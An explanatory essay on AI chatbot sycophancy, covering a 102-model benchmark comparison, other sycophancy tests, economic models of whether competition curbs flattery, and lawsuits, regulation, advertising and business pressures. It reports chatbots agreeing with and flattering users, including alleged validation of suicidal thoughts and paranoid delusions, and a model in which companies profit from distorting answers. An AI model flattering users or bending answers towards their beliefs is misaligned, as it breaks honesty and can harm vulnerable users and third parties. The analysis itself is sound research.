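Conlon and Schwardmann made the broadest comparison across companies. For each of the 30 decisions in their experiment, they wrote two opening messages, one from a user leaning one way and one from a user leaning the other. They sent all 60 messages to each of 102 models from 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The models ranged from early chatbots to 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Another AI model then counted how many points in each reply supported the user's leaning and how many opposed it.

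All 102 models gave more supporting points than opposing ones, and each, on average, agreed with users and flattered them. A few of the earliest models were moderately less sycophantic than the later ones. Since 2024, the share of supporting points has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change (p = 0.77). Flattery and agreement showed no significant trend either.

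Judging by the p-value, the true trend probably lies between a fall of about 1.8 points a year and a rise of about 1.4. A slow improvement is therefore possible, but a dramatic one across the industry is unlikely, at least for this kind of question. The study is also evidence against the idea that companies are competing to flatter users. All the models were less sycophantic than the version Conlon and Schwardmann had deliberately made more sycophantic, so companies could easily make their models flatter users more than they do now.

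Conlon and Schwardmann's results would make sense if companies were matching the level of agreement users like. But models trained in similar ways on similar human choices could also end up with a similar slant without anyone intending it.

The comparison has several weaknesses as a test of what people see in an app:

- It used only the first reply, so it would miss a model that gives way after being challenged.
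- Every model got the same short instructions, not those its own company uses. The researchers also collected some answers from ChatGPT itself, but not from every rival's app.
- In 26.9% of cases the grader found no points on either side. Conlon and Schwardmann counted these as evenly balanced, which pulls the models' averages closer together.
- The grading model was withdrawn during the study, so a newer one scored the models added after April 2026. A stricter or more lenient grader could hide a recent change.
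- Each model counts once, however many people use it. If the most popular chatbots had improved and obscure ones had got worse, the average user would be better off and the trend would still be flat.

When the researchers tested three models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings, the share of supporting points changed by only a few percentage points, and in no consistent direction. Paying for a model that reasons longer may therefore not get users more even-handed advice.

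### Why other benchmarks give different answers

Researchers have built many other tests of sycophancy, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes how they differ.

| Test | What the model faces | What counts as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Rebuttals of its answer, at four levels of strength | Giving way |
| SYCON-Bench | Repeated pushback in a longer conversation | Conceding after fewer rounds |
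| ELEPHANT | Requests for personal advice | Protecting the user's self-image too much |
| BrokenMath | A request to prove something based on a false premise | Accepting the premise |
| PENDULUM | Questions about an image, with pushback that contradicts it | Trusting the user over the image |

A company could do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a model trained to check mathematical premises may not have learned to tell someone that they owe their brother an apology.

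Small details of a test also affect its results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites an experiment in which asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers on average, across seven tasks. It also cites research in which how sycophantic a model appeared depended substantially on whether the user asked a question or made an assertion. SycEval varies both the timing and the strength of its rebuttals, so it can be hard to tell which one made a model change its answer.

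A better score doesn't always mean better judgement, either. A company could improve its model's score on a pushback test by making the model stick to its answers even when a user has spotted a real mistake.

### How models can improve without the average changing

The flat trend across 102 models doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures for GPT-5. OpenAI counted how often answers were sycophantic, probably by looking for fairly clear cases, while Conlon and Schwardmann measured how far the average answer leaned towards the user.

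Training can remove most blatant sycophancy while barely changing the average. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 3 in every 100 answers to everyday questions are blatantly one-sided, with 90% of their points on the user's side, while the other 97 average 61%. The overall average is about 62%. If new training turns two of the three blatant answers into ordinary ones, blatant sycophancy falls by two-thirds, but the average falls by only 0.6 percentage points. The improvement would still be valuable, because the worst answers include those that encourage people to stop taking their medication.

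The questions also differed. OpenAI used messages likely to provoke sycophancy, as well as real conversations, some presumably about relationships or grand personal theories. The economists asked about topics like savings accounts and tax bills, where a model has less opportunity to endorse someone's inflated view of themselves.

Reported improvements also depend on the starting point. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, a model already notorious for flattery. If several companies' models became more sycophantic in early 2025 and less so afterwards, as Gemini's did, each company could truthfully report an improvement even though the linear trend from 2024 to 2026 was flat. This would also fit a modest effect of public awareness, in which criticism leads companies to reverse an unpopular rise in sycophancy and return to roughly the earlier level.

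## Would competition between companies reduce flattery?

Competition should reduce flattery where users can tell that it has made an answer worse, as they often can with computer code. Where they can't, as with much advice about relationships, companies compete on how good the advice seems, and flattery can persist no matter how many companies compete. Economists studying slanted newspapers reached a similar conclusion twenty years ago.

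### The case for market correction

On the optimistic view, a chatbot that praises bad business plans should lose users to its competitors, just as a carmaker loses buyers when its cars break down. OpenAI reasons similarly that people who get real help will keep subscribing. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made a similar argument in an interview with Lenny's Newsletter, pointing to the company's stated aim of helping users thrive rather than maximising engagement. Kelsey Piper's comparison with New Coke makes the case from the customer's side, since people may pick flattery in a quick test and still reject it in daily use.

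Among economists, Conlon and Schwardmann come closest to this view. They conclude that "market forces are not pushing toward greater sycophancy", because their comparison of 102 models showed no upward trend and their participants didn't want more of it. This is good evidence against the idea that companies are competing to flatter users more, but it doesn't show that competition will remove existing flattery.

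In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) make the best theoretical case that competition would help. They ask whether someone can get good advice when every available AI has the wrong aims. In one version of their model, each company commits to how its AI will behave, and the user tries them all and then uses only the one that serves her best. The researchers prove that she does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI, as long as some weighted mix of the companies' aims comes close to her own.

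In one example, a doctor can choose between diagnostic AIs from rival drug companies. Each AI favours its maker's drug, so she can't fully trust any of them. But the biases differ, so they cancel out on average, and each company has to offer her useful advice or lose her to a rival.

This result applies poorly to flattery because the companies are all biased in the same direction. If every company wants to serve the user but also gains something from agreeing with her, any mix of their aims still includes a gain from agreement. The guarantee is then only as good as the least biased company. The proof also assumes that the user can judge how well each AI would serve her, which is hard for someone who mistakes agreement for good advice.

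A follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), finds that many users with different aims can all get good advice if companies tailor their AIs to each user. But this result relies on a similar condition about the companies' aims, and chatbots also flatter users by tailoring answers to them.

More competition can make some users worse off. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) gives an example in which two competing platforms adopt the same strong new model. The platforms become more alike, and users with less common tastes are worse off. People who want blunt criticism could be in that position if most users prefer some validation. Rozado, in *The Age of AI Flattery*, fears that fiercer competition will push developers to put engagement and market share ahead of honesty, much as social media companies learned to show people content that confirms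 their views.

### Four conditions, tested on code and relationships

Competition can reduce flattery only if users see that the advice was bad, trace the harm to the chatbot, suffer that harm themselves and can easily switch to another chatbot. These conditions hold much better for some uses than for others.

| Condition | Computer code | Advice about a relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing that the advice was bad | Often within minutes, when the program fails | After months, or never |
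| Tracing the harm to the chatbot | Usually easy | Hard, because many other things affect a relationship |
| Bearing the cost | Mostly the programmer or employer | Partly the other person |
| Switching cheaply | Easy for a single task | Harder if the chatbot remembers a long history |

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot whether her code can handle an empty file, and it tells her the code is excellent. When she runs the code, it crashes. She knows the praise was wrong and which chatbot gave it, she has lost time, and she can paste the same code into a rival chatbot. OpenAI lost ground to Anthropic mainly in coding and among business customers, which is consistent with this kind of switching, although nobody has shown that sycophancy was the reason.

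Even code only partly meets the conditions. If a chatbot approves a clumsy design, the trouble may start a year later, after several people have changed the program. If it approves code with a security flaw, the people whose data leaks may suffer more than the programmer does. Competition should therefore correct flattery sooner when it concerns whether code runs than when it concerns whether code is well designed.

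Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to skip his brother's wedding over an old argument, and it praises him for protecting his peace. His brother stops calling. The man can't know what would have happened if he had gone, and the advice has made him more certain that he was right, so he may take the silence as further proof that his brother is unreasonable. Cheng and colleagues warn that such effects can build on each other, because people who trust an agreeable chatbot more may also use it more. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, quotes their view that there has been "little incentive for sycophancy to diminish".

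The brother is also harmed, but he isn't the customer and can't cancel the subscription. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) makes a similar point about companies and politicians who use AI to win over audiences: the deception typically harms the public, while the organisation using the AI pays only if a court finds it liable. Economists call this a market failure. Competition doesn't correct it, because sellers don't lose business by harming people who were never going to buy from them.

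Switching chatbots is easy in principle, and about one in five AI users already has more than one app. But many chatbots save details from earlier conversations, so someone who wants a fresh opinion on an argument about a family wedding, for example, would have to explain the background again. The people who would benefit most from switching may also have the most to repeat. Switching may make little difference, though, if the new chatbot is just as agreeable.

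Users sometimes do get feedback on a chatbot's help with relationships. In Anthropic's study, some Claude users sent messages that the chatbot had drafted, regretted it and gave those conversations poor ratings. They had noticed the harm and knew the chatbot had written the words. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice to do nothing is much less likely to get such a clear signal.

### Why competition doesn't remove slant from newspapers

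News is the closest precedent, because people also buy newspapers partly to learn the truth and partly to enjoy reading them. In *Another View of News Bias as Selling Point*, Postrel asks why, if bias is a product flaw, competition doesn't reduce it the way it reduces how often cars need repairs. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) answer in *The Market for News* that many readers don't consider bias a flaw.

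In their model, a reader dislikes two things about a story: how far it departs from the facts, and how far it departs from what the reader believes. The story that suits the reader best is a weighted average of the two:

story = (*φ* × belief + *χ* × facts) / (*φ* + *χ*)

Here *φ* is how much the reader likes to have beliefs confirmed, and *χ* is how much the reader dislikes slant. Suppose the facts about the economy deserve a 2 on a scale from gloomy to cheerful, and the reader believes they deserve a 6. If *φ* and *χ* are equal, the newspaper does best by printing a story that rates a 4. It can do this without lying, by leaving out some of the gloomy facts.

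If all readers share that belief, a second newspaper can't win them over by printing a 2, because they prefer a 4. It can only compete by charging less. In the model, competition drives the price down to the cost of production, and both papers print the same slanted story that a monopoly would print. If readers want only accuracy, *φ* is zero and neither a monopoly nor two rivals slant the news.

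Competition between newspapers can increase slant when readers disagree. Suppose readers' beliefs range evenly from −1 to 1. A monopoly that wants to reach everyone slants towards the middle, while two rivals slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, beyond even the most extreme readers. Being so different lets them avoid a price war. A reader who buys both newspapers benefits, because each prints the facts that the other leaves out.

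This precedent is more discouraging for chatbots, because a newspaper prints one story for all its readers but a chatbot can slant its answer towards each user separately. Each user is then like a town where everyone shares one belief, and in such a town competition lowers the price of newspapers without changing their slant. This is an inference from Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, which doesn't cover chatbots, but it fits the evidence that people like a certain amount of agreement and already get about that much.

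Comparing sources also helps less when they slant in the same direction. Someone who reads two such newspapers learns no more than they would from the less slanted one alone. Telling two chatbots the same story about a quarrel has the same problem, since both are likely to take the user's side.

Newspaper bias can also start with journalists rather than readers. Baron's *Persistent Media Bias* models a news organisation that profits from giving its journalists freedom and so tolerates the resulting bias. In this model, sceptical readers value the paper less and the organisation lowers its price, but competition doesn't eliminate the bias. If the chatbot market works like this, growing public awareness of flattery might lower what people will pay for chatbots without making the answers more candid.

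### When the truth comes out

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in a 2006 paper, *Media Bias and Reputation*, that bias can arise even if readers want only accuracy. Readers often can't check a story, so they judge the newspaper partly by whether the story seems plausible. As Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains, a newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy may then leave out evidence that contradicts its readers' beliefs, even if it thinks the evidence is true.

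Suppose, for example, that 80% of new medicines work and readers know this. A perfect newspaper would report failure for 20% of them. An honest newspaper that is right only 70% of the time would report failure for 38% (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7). Because the weaker newspaper is nearly twice as likely to report a failure, sensible readers will think less of any newspaper that reports one. The weaker newspaper can therefore protect its reputation by withholding some of its negative findings.

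This kind of bias shrinks when readers later find out whether a medicine worked, because a newspaper that hid its doubts then looks worse than one that reported them. Competition can reduce the bias by making the truth more likely to come out, since a rival can print what the first newspaper suppressed.

Showing people that a chatbot's answer was wrong should help if they take agreement as a sign of accuracy, but it may change little if they simply enjoy agreement. Both explanations probably apply, since participants in several experiments liked agreeable answers and also considered them unbiased. Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument depends on people getting this kind of feedback. Programmers do, but the man who missed the wedding mostly doesn't. A rival company can't supply it, because no company knows what would have happened if he had attended.

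### A company that wants its chatbot to look reliable

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI companies. (Xiaoyu Cheng is an economist, not the Cheng who led the experiments on personal conflicts.) They show that a company can gain from sycophancy even if nobody enjoys or rewards agreement, as long as the company wants its chatbot to look as reliable on every subject as it is on the subjects the company advertises.

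Imagine that someone plans to open a café and asks a chatbot how much profit it will make. The model has five parts:

- **The user's prior.** Before asking, the user expects £50,000 a year, and the chatbot knows this. The expectation is reasonable but uncertain. One unit in the model is £10,000, and a prior precision of 1 means that the true profit typically differs from the expected figure by about one unit.
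- **Actual precision.** The chatbot has some evidence of its own, and its honest estimate mixes this with the prior. If its evidence deserves a weight of 0.5 and points to £30,000, its honest estimate is £40,000.
- **Advertised precision.** The company has advertised how good the chatbot is at, say, graduate-level maths. A chatbot that was equally good at predicting café profits could give its evidence a weight of 0.8, so from the same evidence it would estimate £34,000.
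- **Checking.** The user may check the answer, which reveals the true profit. The chance of a check can depend on how far the answer is from what the user expected.
- **The company's choice.** The company decides in advance how the chatbot will turn its honest estimates into answers. The user knows this policy but doesn't know whether the chatbot is as good on cafés as advertised. The company wants the user to stay as confident as possible that it is.

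An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's prior than the chatbot's honest estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away. If the honest estimate is £40,000 and the user's prior is well above that, an answer of £44,000 is sycophantic and one of £37,000 is exaggerated.

The company's loss is the average damage that answers and checks do to the user's confidence. It has three parts:

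loss = *mismatch* + *D*₀ × *chance of a check* + average of [*chance of a check* × *distortion*²] / 2*v*

The mismatch measures how much the chatbot's usual spread of answers differs from the advertised chatbot's. *D*₀ is the average penalty from a check when the chatbot is honest. It is above zero because a less accurate chatbot's honest answers tend to be further from the truth. The last part is the extra penalty for being caught with a distorted answer. The distortion is the distance between the answer and the honest estimate, and *v* is the uncertainty that would remain even with the advertised chatbot.

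In the café example, *D*₀ is about 0.29 and *v* is 0.2. If a user was 50% sure that the chatbot was as good as advertised, checking an honest answer would, on average, lower that to about 43%.

### Why the company first exaggerates

Agreeing with users can make a chatbot look reliable when a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a medicine works. Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspapers agree with their readers for this reason. But agreement would make the company's chatbot look less reliable, because a profit can be any number, and a chatbot with good evidence tends to give answers further from users' expectations than one with weak evidence. Over many cafés, the advertised chatbot's answers would typically differ from those expectations by about £8,900, and the actual chatbot's honest answers by only about £7,100. Users could tell from this difference that the actual chatbot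 had weaker evidence than advertised.

If no one checks the answers, the company can hide this completely by stretching every answer's distance from the user's expectation by a factor of √(0.8/0.5), or about 1.26. Checking makes stretching riskier, because a stretched answer tends to be farther from the truth.

| Share of answers users check | Stretching factor | Answer when the honest estimate is £40,000 |
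|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | £37,400 |
| Half | 1.14 | £38,600 |
| All | 1.09 | £39,100 |

So the company still exaggerates slightly even when users check everything. Cheng and Reshidi prove that this holds for any constant rate of checking, as long as the advertised precision is higher than the actual one. A small exaggeration makes the chatbot look noticeably more like the advertised one, while the penalty is tiny because it grows with the square of the distortion. They also prove more generally that complete honesty is never the company's best policy, however users decide what to check.

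### How selective checking produces flattery

People usually check an answer more often when it surprises them. Someone who expects an answer of £50,000 may accept £49,000 without checking but investigate £30,000. Even an honest answer loses the company some trust when users check it, so the company has a reason to keep answers close to what users expect.

In the café example, suppose users almost never check answers that match their expectations and almost always check the rest. The advertised chatbot would give answers very close to the user's expectation only 79% as often as the actual chatbot does when it is honest, which gives the company a reason to exaggerate. But the burden of checking makes a checked answer worth only about 75% as much to the company as an unchecked one, which gives it a slightly stronger reason to flatter. The company's ideal mix therefore contains about 6% more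 answers close to the user's expectation than honesty would produce (0.791/0.747 ≈ 1.06), and it can get them only by moving some honest estimates towards what the user already thinks.

The effect is small in this example, and modest extra checking weakens it. If users also checked more than about 19% of unsurprising answers, Cheng and Reshidi's simplest condition would no longer guarantee any sycophancy. The effect is much larger when the gap between advertising and reality is wide. In their own illustration, the advertised weight is 0.97, the actual weight is 0.3, and the chance of a check rises from zero for unsurprising answers to a quarter for surprising ones. The best policy is then sycophantic for about 85% of the chatbot's estimates and exaggerates only the most surprising ones.

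They prove two general versions of this result. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, every optimal policy is sycophantic some of the time. For any fixed range of estimates where checking rises with surprise, every optimal policy is sycophantic throughout that range if the advertised precision is high enough. Competition might therefore increase flattery if companies compete by advertising ever greater abilities, because a user who expects near perfection learns more from each mistake.

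The theory also predicts that sycophancy varies by subject. It disappears when a chatbot is almost as good on a subject as its company advertises, which may be true of coding. When advertised precision is very high, the distortion is larger on subjects where more uncertainty remains after the chatbot has considered its evidence. Cheng and Reshidi cite research in which models gave in to users' wrong answers more often on international law than on elementary maths, but that doesn't show that differences in checking caused this.

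Relationship advice fits the theory less well. Nobody can look up whether a man should have gone to a wedding, and if users can't check any answers, the theory predicts exaggeration rather than flattery. Users can roughly check surprising advice by asking a friend. But chatbots' agreement with users about personal conflicts is easier to explain if users enjoy it and chatbots are trained on users' choices, and the theory excludes both factors by design.

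### What if aware users check agreeable answers more?

Someone who has learned that chatbots flatter might start to distrust agreement and check it more often than disagreement. Cheng and Reshidi don't analyse this case, but judging by their model, the company would then have a reason to move answers away from what the user expects, because answers close to that expectation would be riskier to give. Honesty would still not be the company's best policy, because their finding that it isn't applies to every pattern of checking. The chatbot would probably exaggerate, finding more fault with the café than its evidence supports, because users would be less suspicious of criticism.

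The same would happen if awareness only led users to check agreeable answers as often as surprising ones, because any constant rate of checking produces exaggeration. Frequent checks could keep the exaggeration mild. In the example, an answer of £39,100 is only £900 below the honest £40,000.

Real companies may also gain directly from agreeing with users, which would pull answers back towards the user's view. The two distortions could then partly cancel, so more suspicious users might get more accurate answers even though no company was trying to be honest. This is also an inference, and the balance would depend on how much users enjoy agreement and how often they check the answers.

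It makes sense for someone who only wants an accurate estimate to check agreeable answers more than surprising ones. In the model, when the chatbot is honest, a bold answer is more likely to come from a highly accurate chatbot, so the user learns more from checking a cautious answer. People may check surprising answers instead because acting on them has bigger consequences, such as giving up on the café.

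There is little sign yet that awareness changes what people check. The warning labels in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment lowered trust slightly but didn't clearly make people less sure they were right. Some Reddit users do test ChatGPT's praise, but this takes effort just after hearing good news. Running a program that a chatbot has praised is also much easier than asking a brother whether he is still hurt.

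## Do lawsuits, regulators, advertising and business customers change what flattery is worth?

Lawsuits and state officials have made it riskier to release a chatbot that validates people in crisis. Business customers also make flattery less profitable when they can check the chatbot's work, while advertising can make it more profitable. These pressures can affect companies even if most users never change their habits.

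### What families allege about validation

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT began as his homework helper, became his closest confidant and validated his suicidal thoughts. They blame "deliberate design choices" in GPT-4o, including its memory, its human-like expressions of empathy and "heightened sycophancy". They say OpenAI was competing with Google and believed users' emotional reliance would help it dominate the market.

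According to the complaint, Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, and he and the chatbot eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. Even if these figures are right, they don't show that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter him, since someone in distress might write constantly to any chatbot that answers.

The Raines also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". This is weaker evidence about Adam's conversations than it appears, because OpenAI was explaining the update it released on 24 April, and Adam died on 11 April. In his last two weeks he may have been using GG, the March version, which Altman also seems to have considered too sycophantic.

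OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts years before he began using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

Whether OpenAI intended the sycophancy may matter less in court than in public debate. Two of the Raines' seven claims rely on strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A company that made its model sycophantic by accident, as OpenAI says it did in April 2025, could still lose such a case.

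Lawsuits can also make companies pay for harm to people who aren't their customers, which competition doesn't do. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT "validated a user's paranoid delusions about his own mother" (Fortune, 2025). Adams could not have protected herself by choosing a more candid chatbot, because her son was the one talking to ChatGPT.

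Public awareness helped to shape these cases. The Center for Humane Technology advised the Raines' lawyers on launching their suit and promoted the message that sycophancy had contributed to the harm, according to its *Litigation Case Study*. The word was already familiar from the April rollback. Sycophancy may therefore be prominent in the complaints partly because lawyers and campaigners expected people to recognise it.

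### What the courts have decided

No court has yet ruled in these cases that ChatGPT's validation caused a death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on 1 December 2026, describes families who are still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

The procedural rulings so far have mostly allowed cases to continue, without deciding whether the claims are true. In an earlier suit against Character.AI, a company that offers chatbot characters, a judge let most of the claims go ahead and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over the Soelberg and Adams deaths, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful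 death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports.

California has grouped many of the cases under one judge. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raines' suit and one by Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a mathematical breakthrough. By July 2026 there were about two dozen suits. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

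Companies have changed some of their conduct since the suits began. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Two months later, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters, even though it would lose some of its most engaged users. The timing suggests litigation mattered, but both companies also faced pressure from politicians and the press.

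The lawsuits are harder to credit with making ChatGPT less sycophantic, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 against sycophancy and released it 19 days before the Raines filed their complaint.

Lawsuits also concentrate on the worst outcomes. A company can reduce its legal risk by detecting signs of suicide or psychosis and handling those conversations differently, without making its chatbot less agreeable in ordinary ones. The man whose chatbot praised him for missing his brother's wedding has probably suffered a loss, but he is unlikely to sue and would struggle to prove how much the advice had harmed him.

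### The attorneys general's letter

On 9 December 2025, attorneys general from 42 US states and territories wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They warned that such outputs might break consumer protection law, which state attorneys general enforce. They called sycophancy a "dark pattern", meaning a design that manipulates users or impairs their ability to choose freely.

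The letter shows how research can become legal pressure. The officials cited Sharma and colleagues' finding that training on human preferences can favour agreement over truth, and OpenAI's own account of how thumbs-up data had contributed to the April update. Companies may have learned from this that opponents can use a frank explanation of a mistake against them, which could discourage them from publishing more such explanations.

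The officials' definitions are very broad. They count an output as "delusional" if it is false, likely to mislead or anthropomorphic (makes the chatbot seem human). Read literally, that includes an incorrect date and might include "I'm sorry to hear that". A company could reduce the number of outputs that count as delusional by making its chatbot colder, without making it any more willing to disagree.

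The letter contains 16 requests. These five bear most directly on sycophancy:

| Request | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Test for harmful sycophancy and publish the results before release | Outsiders could check for improvement if the tests stayed comparable |
| Keep a warning permanently visible where users type | Probably small, since a similar warning slightly lowered trust without clearly reducing the chatbot's influence |
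| Train everyone who provides feedback for training models | Could help hired raters, but a company can't realistically train every user who clicks thumbs-up |
| Separate revenue decisions from safety decisions | Could make it harder to release a model like HH because people return to it |
| Tell users when they have received a harmful sycophantic answer | More specific than a general warning, but the company has to detect the answer first |

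The last request is the most interesting because a notice could tell people whether their own chatbot had misled them in a particular conversation, which a general warning can't do. But the notice might arrive after they had acted on the advice, and they would learn to ignore a detector that was often wrong.

The officials asked for commitments by 16 January 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* points out that joint letters like this have no legal force. OpenAI's reports on its new models in August and September 2026 gave no sycophancy scores, so the company did not consistently follow the request to publish them. It may have made other changes privately.

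Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Six of these nine states had already signed the letter, judging by the list in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states present sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and dependency. No court has yet upheld these allegations either.

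If the states win, a company could reduce its risk by making its chatbot safer or by promising less about it. Promising less would be cheaper but would do little for users. The company might remove a reassuring sentence from an advertisement and leave the chatbot as agreeable as before.

### What regulators and new laws require

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and Google's parent, Alphabet, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm, especially to children. The companies had to answer, but the orders did not require them to change their products. Still, a company's internal data could show whether it had knowingly accepted more sycophancy to increase use.

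Several laws deal with manipulation, children's safety or prolonged use. The entries for Maryland and Vermont follow the descriptions in the attorneys general's letter.

| Law | What it requires | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | Regular reminders that the companion is not human, and a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts | Agreement in ordinary conversations |
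| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Disclosure that a companion chatbot is AI where people might be misled, a suicide-prevention procedure, and break reminders for known minors | One-sided advice to adults |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation, in force since February 2025 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Probably most everyday validation |
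| Maryland's children's law | No encouraging children to act against their best interests, and assessments of a product's impact | Adults |
| Vermont's design code | A duty of care towards children who use online products | Adults |

These laws make it more expensive for companies to ignore a user in danger, but they barely change how profitable everyday flattery is. A companion chatbot could remind a man every three hours that it isn't human and still tell him that his wife is entirely to blame. The reminders may not help much, since AI labels didn't reduce a chatbot's influence in experiments.

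An early version of California's bill addressed the commercial incentive more directly by restricting unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage people to use a companion chatbot more, but legislators removed these restrictions before passing the law. Sycophancy would be difficult to regulate in the same way, because legislators would find it much harder to specify how often a chatbot should tell users they are wrong than how often a reminder must appear.

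### Why advertising could make flattery more valuable

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, after a "code red" in December 2025 delayed the work. It showed the ads to US adults on the free version or the cheapest paid plan. Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that two years earlier, Altman had called advertising a "last resort".

A company that sells ads has more reason to keep free users talking, because ads can make longer conversations profitable. As an invented example, suppose each answer costs a company half a cent to produce, and flattery leads a free user to ask for 20 more answers a week. Without ads, those answers cost the company 10 cents and bring in nothing immediately. If the user sees an ad worth 3 cents after every fourth answer, the same answers bring in 15 cents, and the company makes a profit of 5 cents.

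Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, resigned when the test began and explained why in a *New York Times* essay. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) notes that she doesn't consider ads bad in themselves, because models are expensive to run. Her main concern was that OpenAI could manipulate people using what they had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* describes her doubts that the company's safeguards would last.

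Hitzig also argued in the essay that OpenAI was already trying to increase daily active users, probably by making its model more flattering, and that ad revenue would give it stronger reasons to weaken its own rules. The first claim fits what journalists have reported about HH and the company's growth targets. The second is a prediction that can't be tested with the first few months of ads.

OpenAI replies that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it labels them clearly and that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The promise about answers does not address flattery, because a chatbot could ignore advertisers' wishes and still tell users what they want to hear. The promise about time is more relevant, but the company could still pursue daily visits, and someone who opens ChatGPT every morning for encouragement will see more ads than someone who opens it once a week.

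OpenAI also said it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. This weakens the incentive to prolong the conversations in which validation may do most harm. Advertisers may also pay more to reach someone shopping for a washing machine than someone describing a family quarrel. Still, a person who comes to trust ChatGPT during the quarrel may return to it when buying the washing machine, so a company could profit from validating users even in conversations where it shows no ads.

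There is no good evidence yet that ads have made ChatGPT more sycophantic. OpenAI made its default model's tone more restrained the week its ad test began, and cut teasing phrases the following month. Those changes are evidence against an immediate shift towards engagement at any cost, but they concerned tone, and OpenAI didn't publish a measure of the model's agreement with users for either change.

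Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of ads. It argued that advertising would give it an incentive to maximise the time people spend with Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. Turning down ad revenue is a more costly signal than a slogan about honesty. But Anthropic still sells subscriptions, and a person who feels understood by Claude may be more likely to renew one. The company could also change its mind about ads, as Altman did.

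### Customers who pay for correct work

Businesses have more reason than most individuals to object to flattery, and they are better able to detect it. Before signing a contract, a bank can give several chatbots the same 500 tasks and count how often each one approves faulty calculations.

In 2025, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, filed a bug report about how often it said "You're absolutely right!", and many others joined in. Anthropic has since instructed the model in Claude Code to put technical accuracy ahead of validating the user's beliefs, and to avoid unnecessary praise. This is what the programmers wanted, but it's unclear how much of the change was due to their complaints and how much to Anthropic's existing research on sycophancy.

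Business customers matter more to some AI companies than to others. According to press reports in late 2025, businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, while consumers provided about 70% of OpenAI's. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison gives little evidence that Anthropic's models are clearly less sycophantic, as they should be if the source of revenue were decisive. All 102 models, including Claude models, favoured the user's side.

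Some businesses don't want a candid chatbot. A software firm checking its own code benefits from criticism, but a shop that uses a chatbot to serve customers may prefer one that compliments the customers' taste. The manager who buys the chatbot may also judge it by its manner. During a ten-minute trial before the purchase, a manager can enjoy hearing that the company's strategy is excellent, just as any other user can.

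Even when a business insists on accuracy, other users may not benefit. Anthropic's instructions against praise apply to a programming tool, and OpenAI offers Professional and Efficient styles alongside a warmer default. An AI company can therefore sell blunt code reviews to a bank and still reassure the bank's employees about their quarrels when they use its chatbot outside work.
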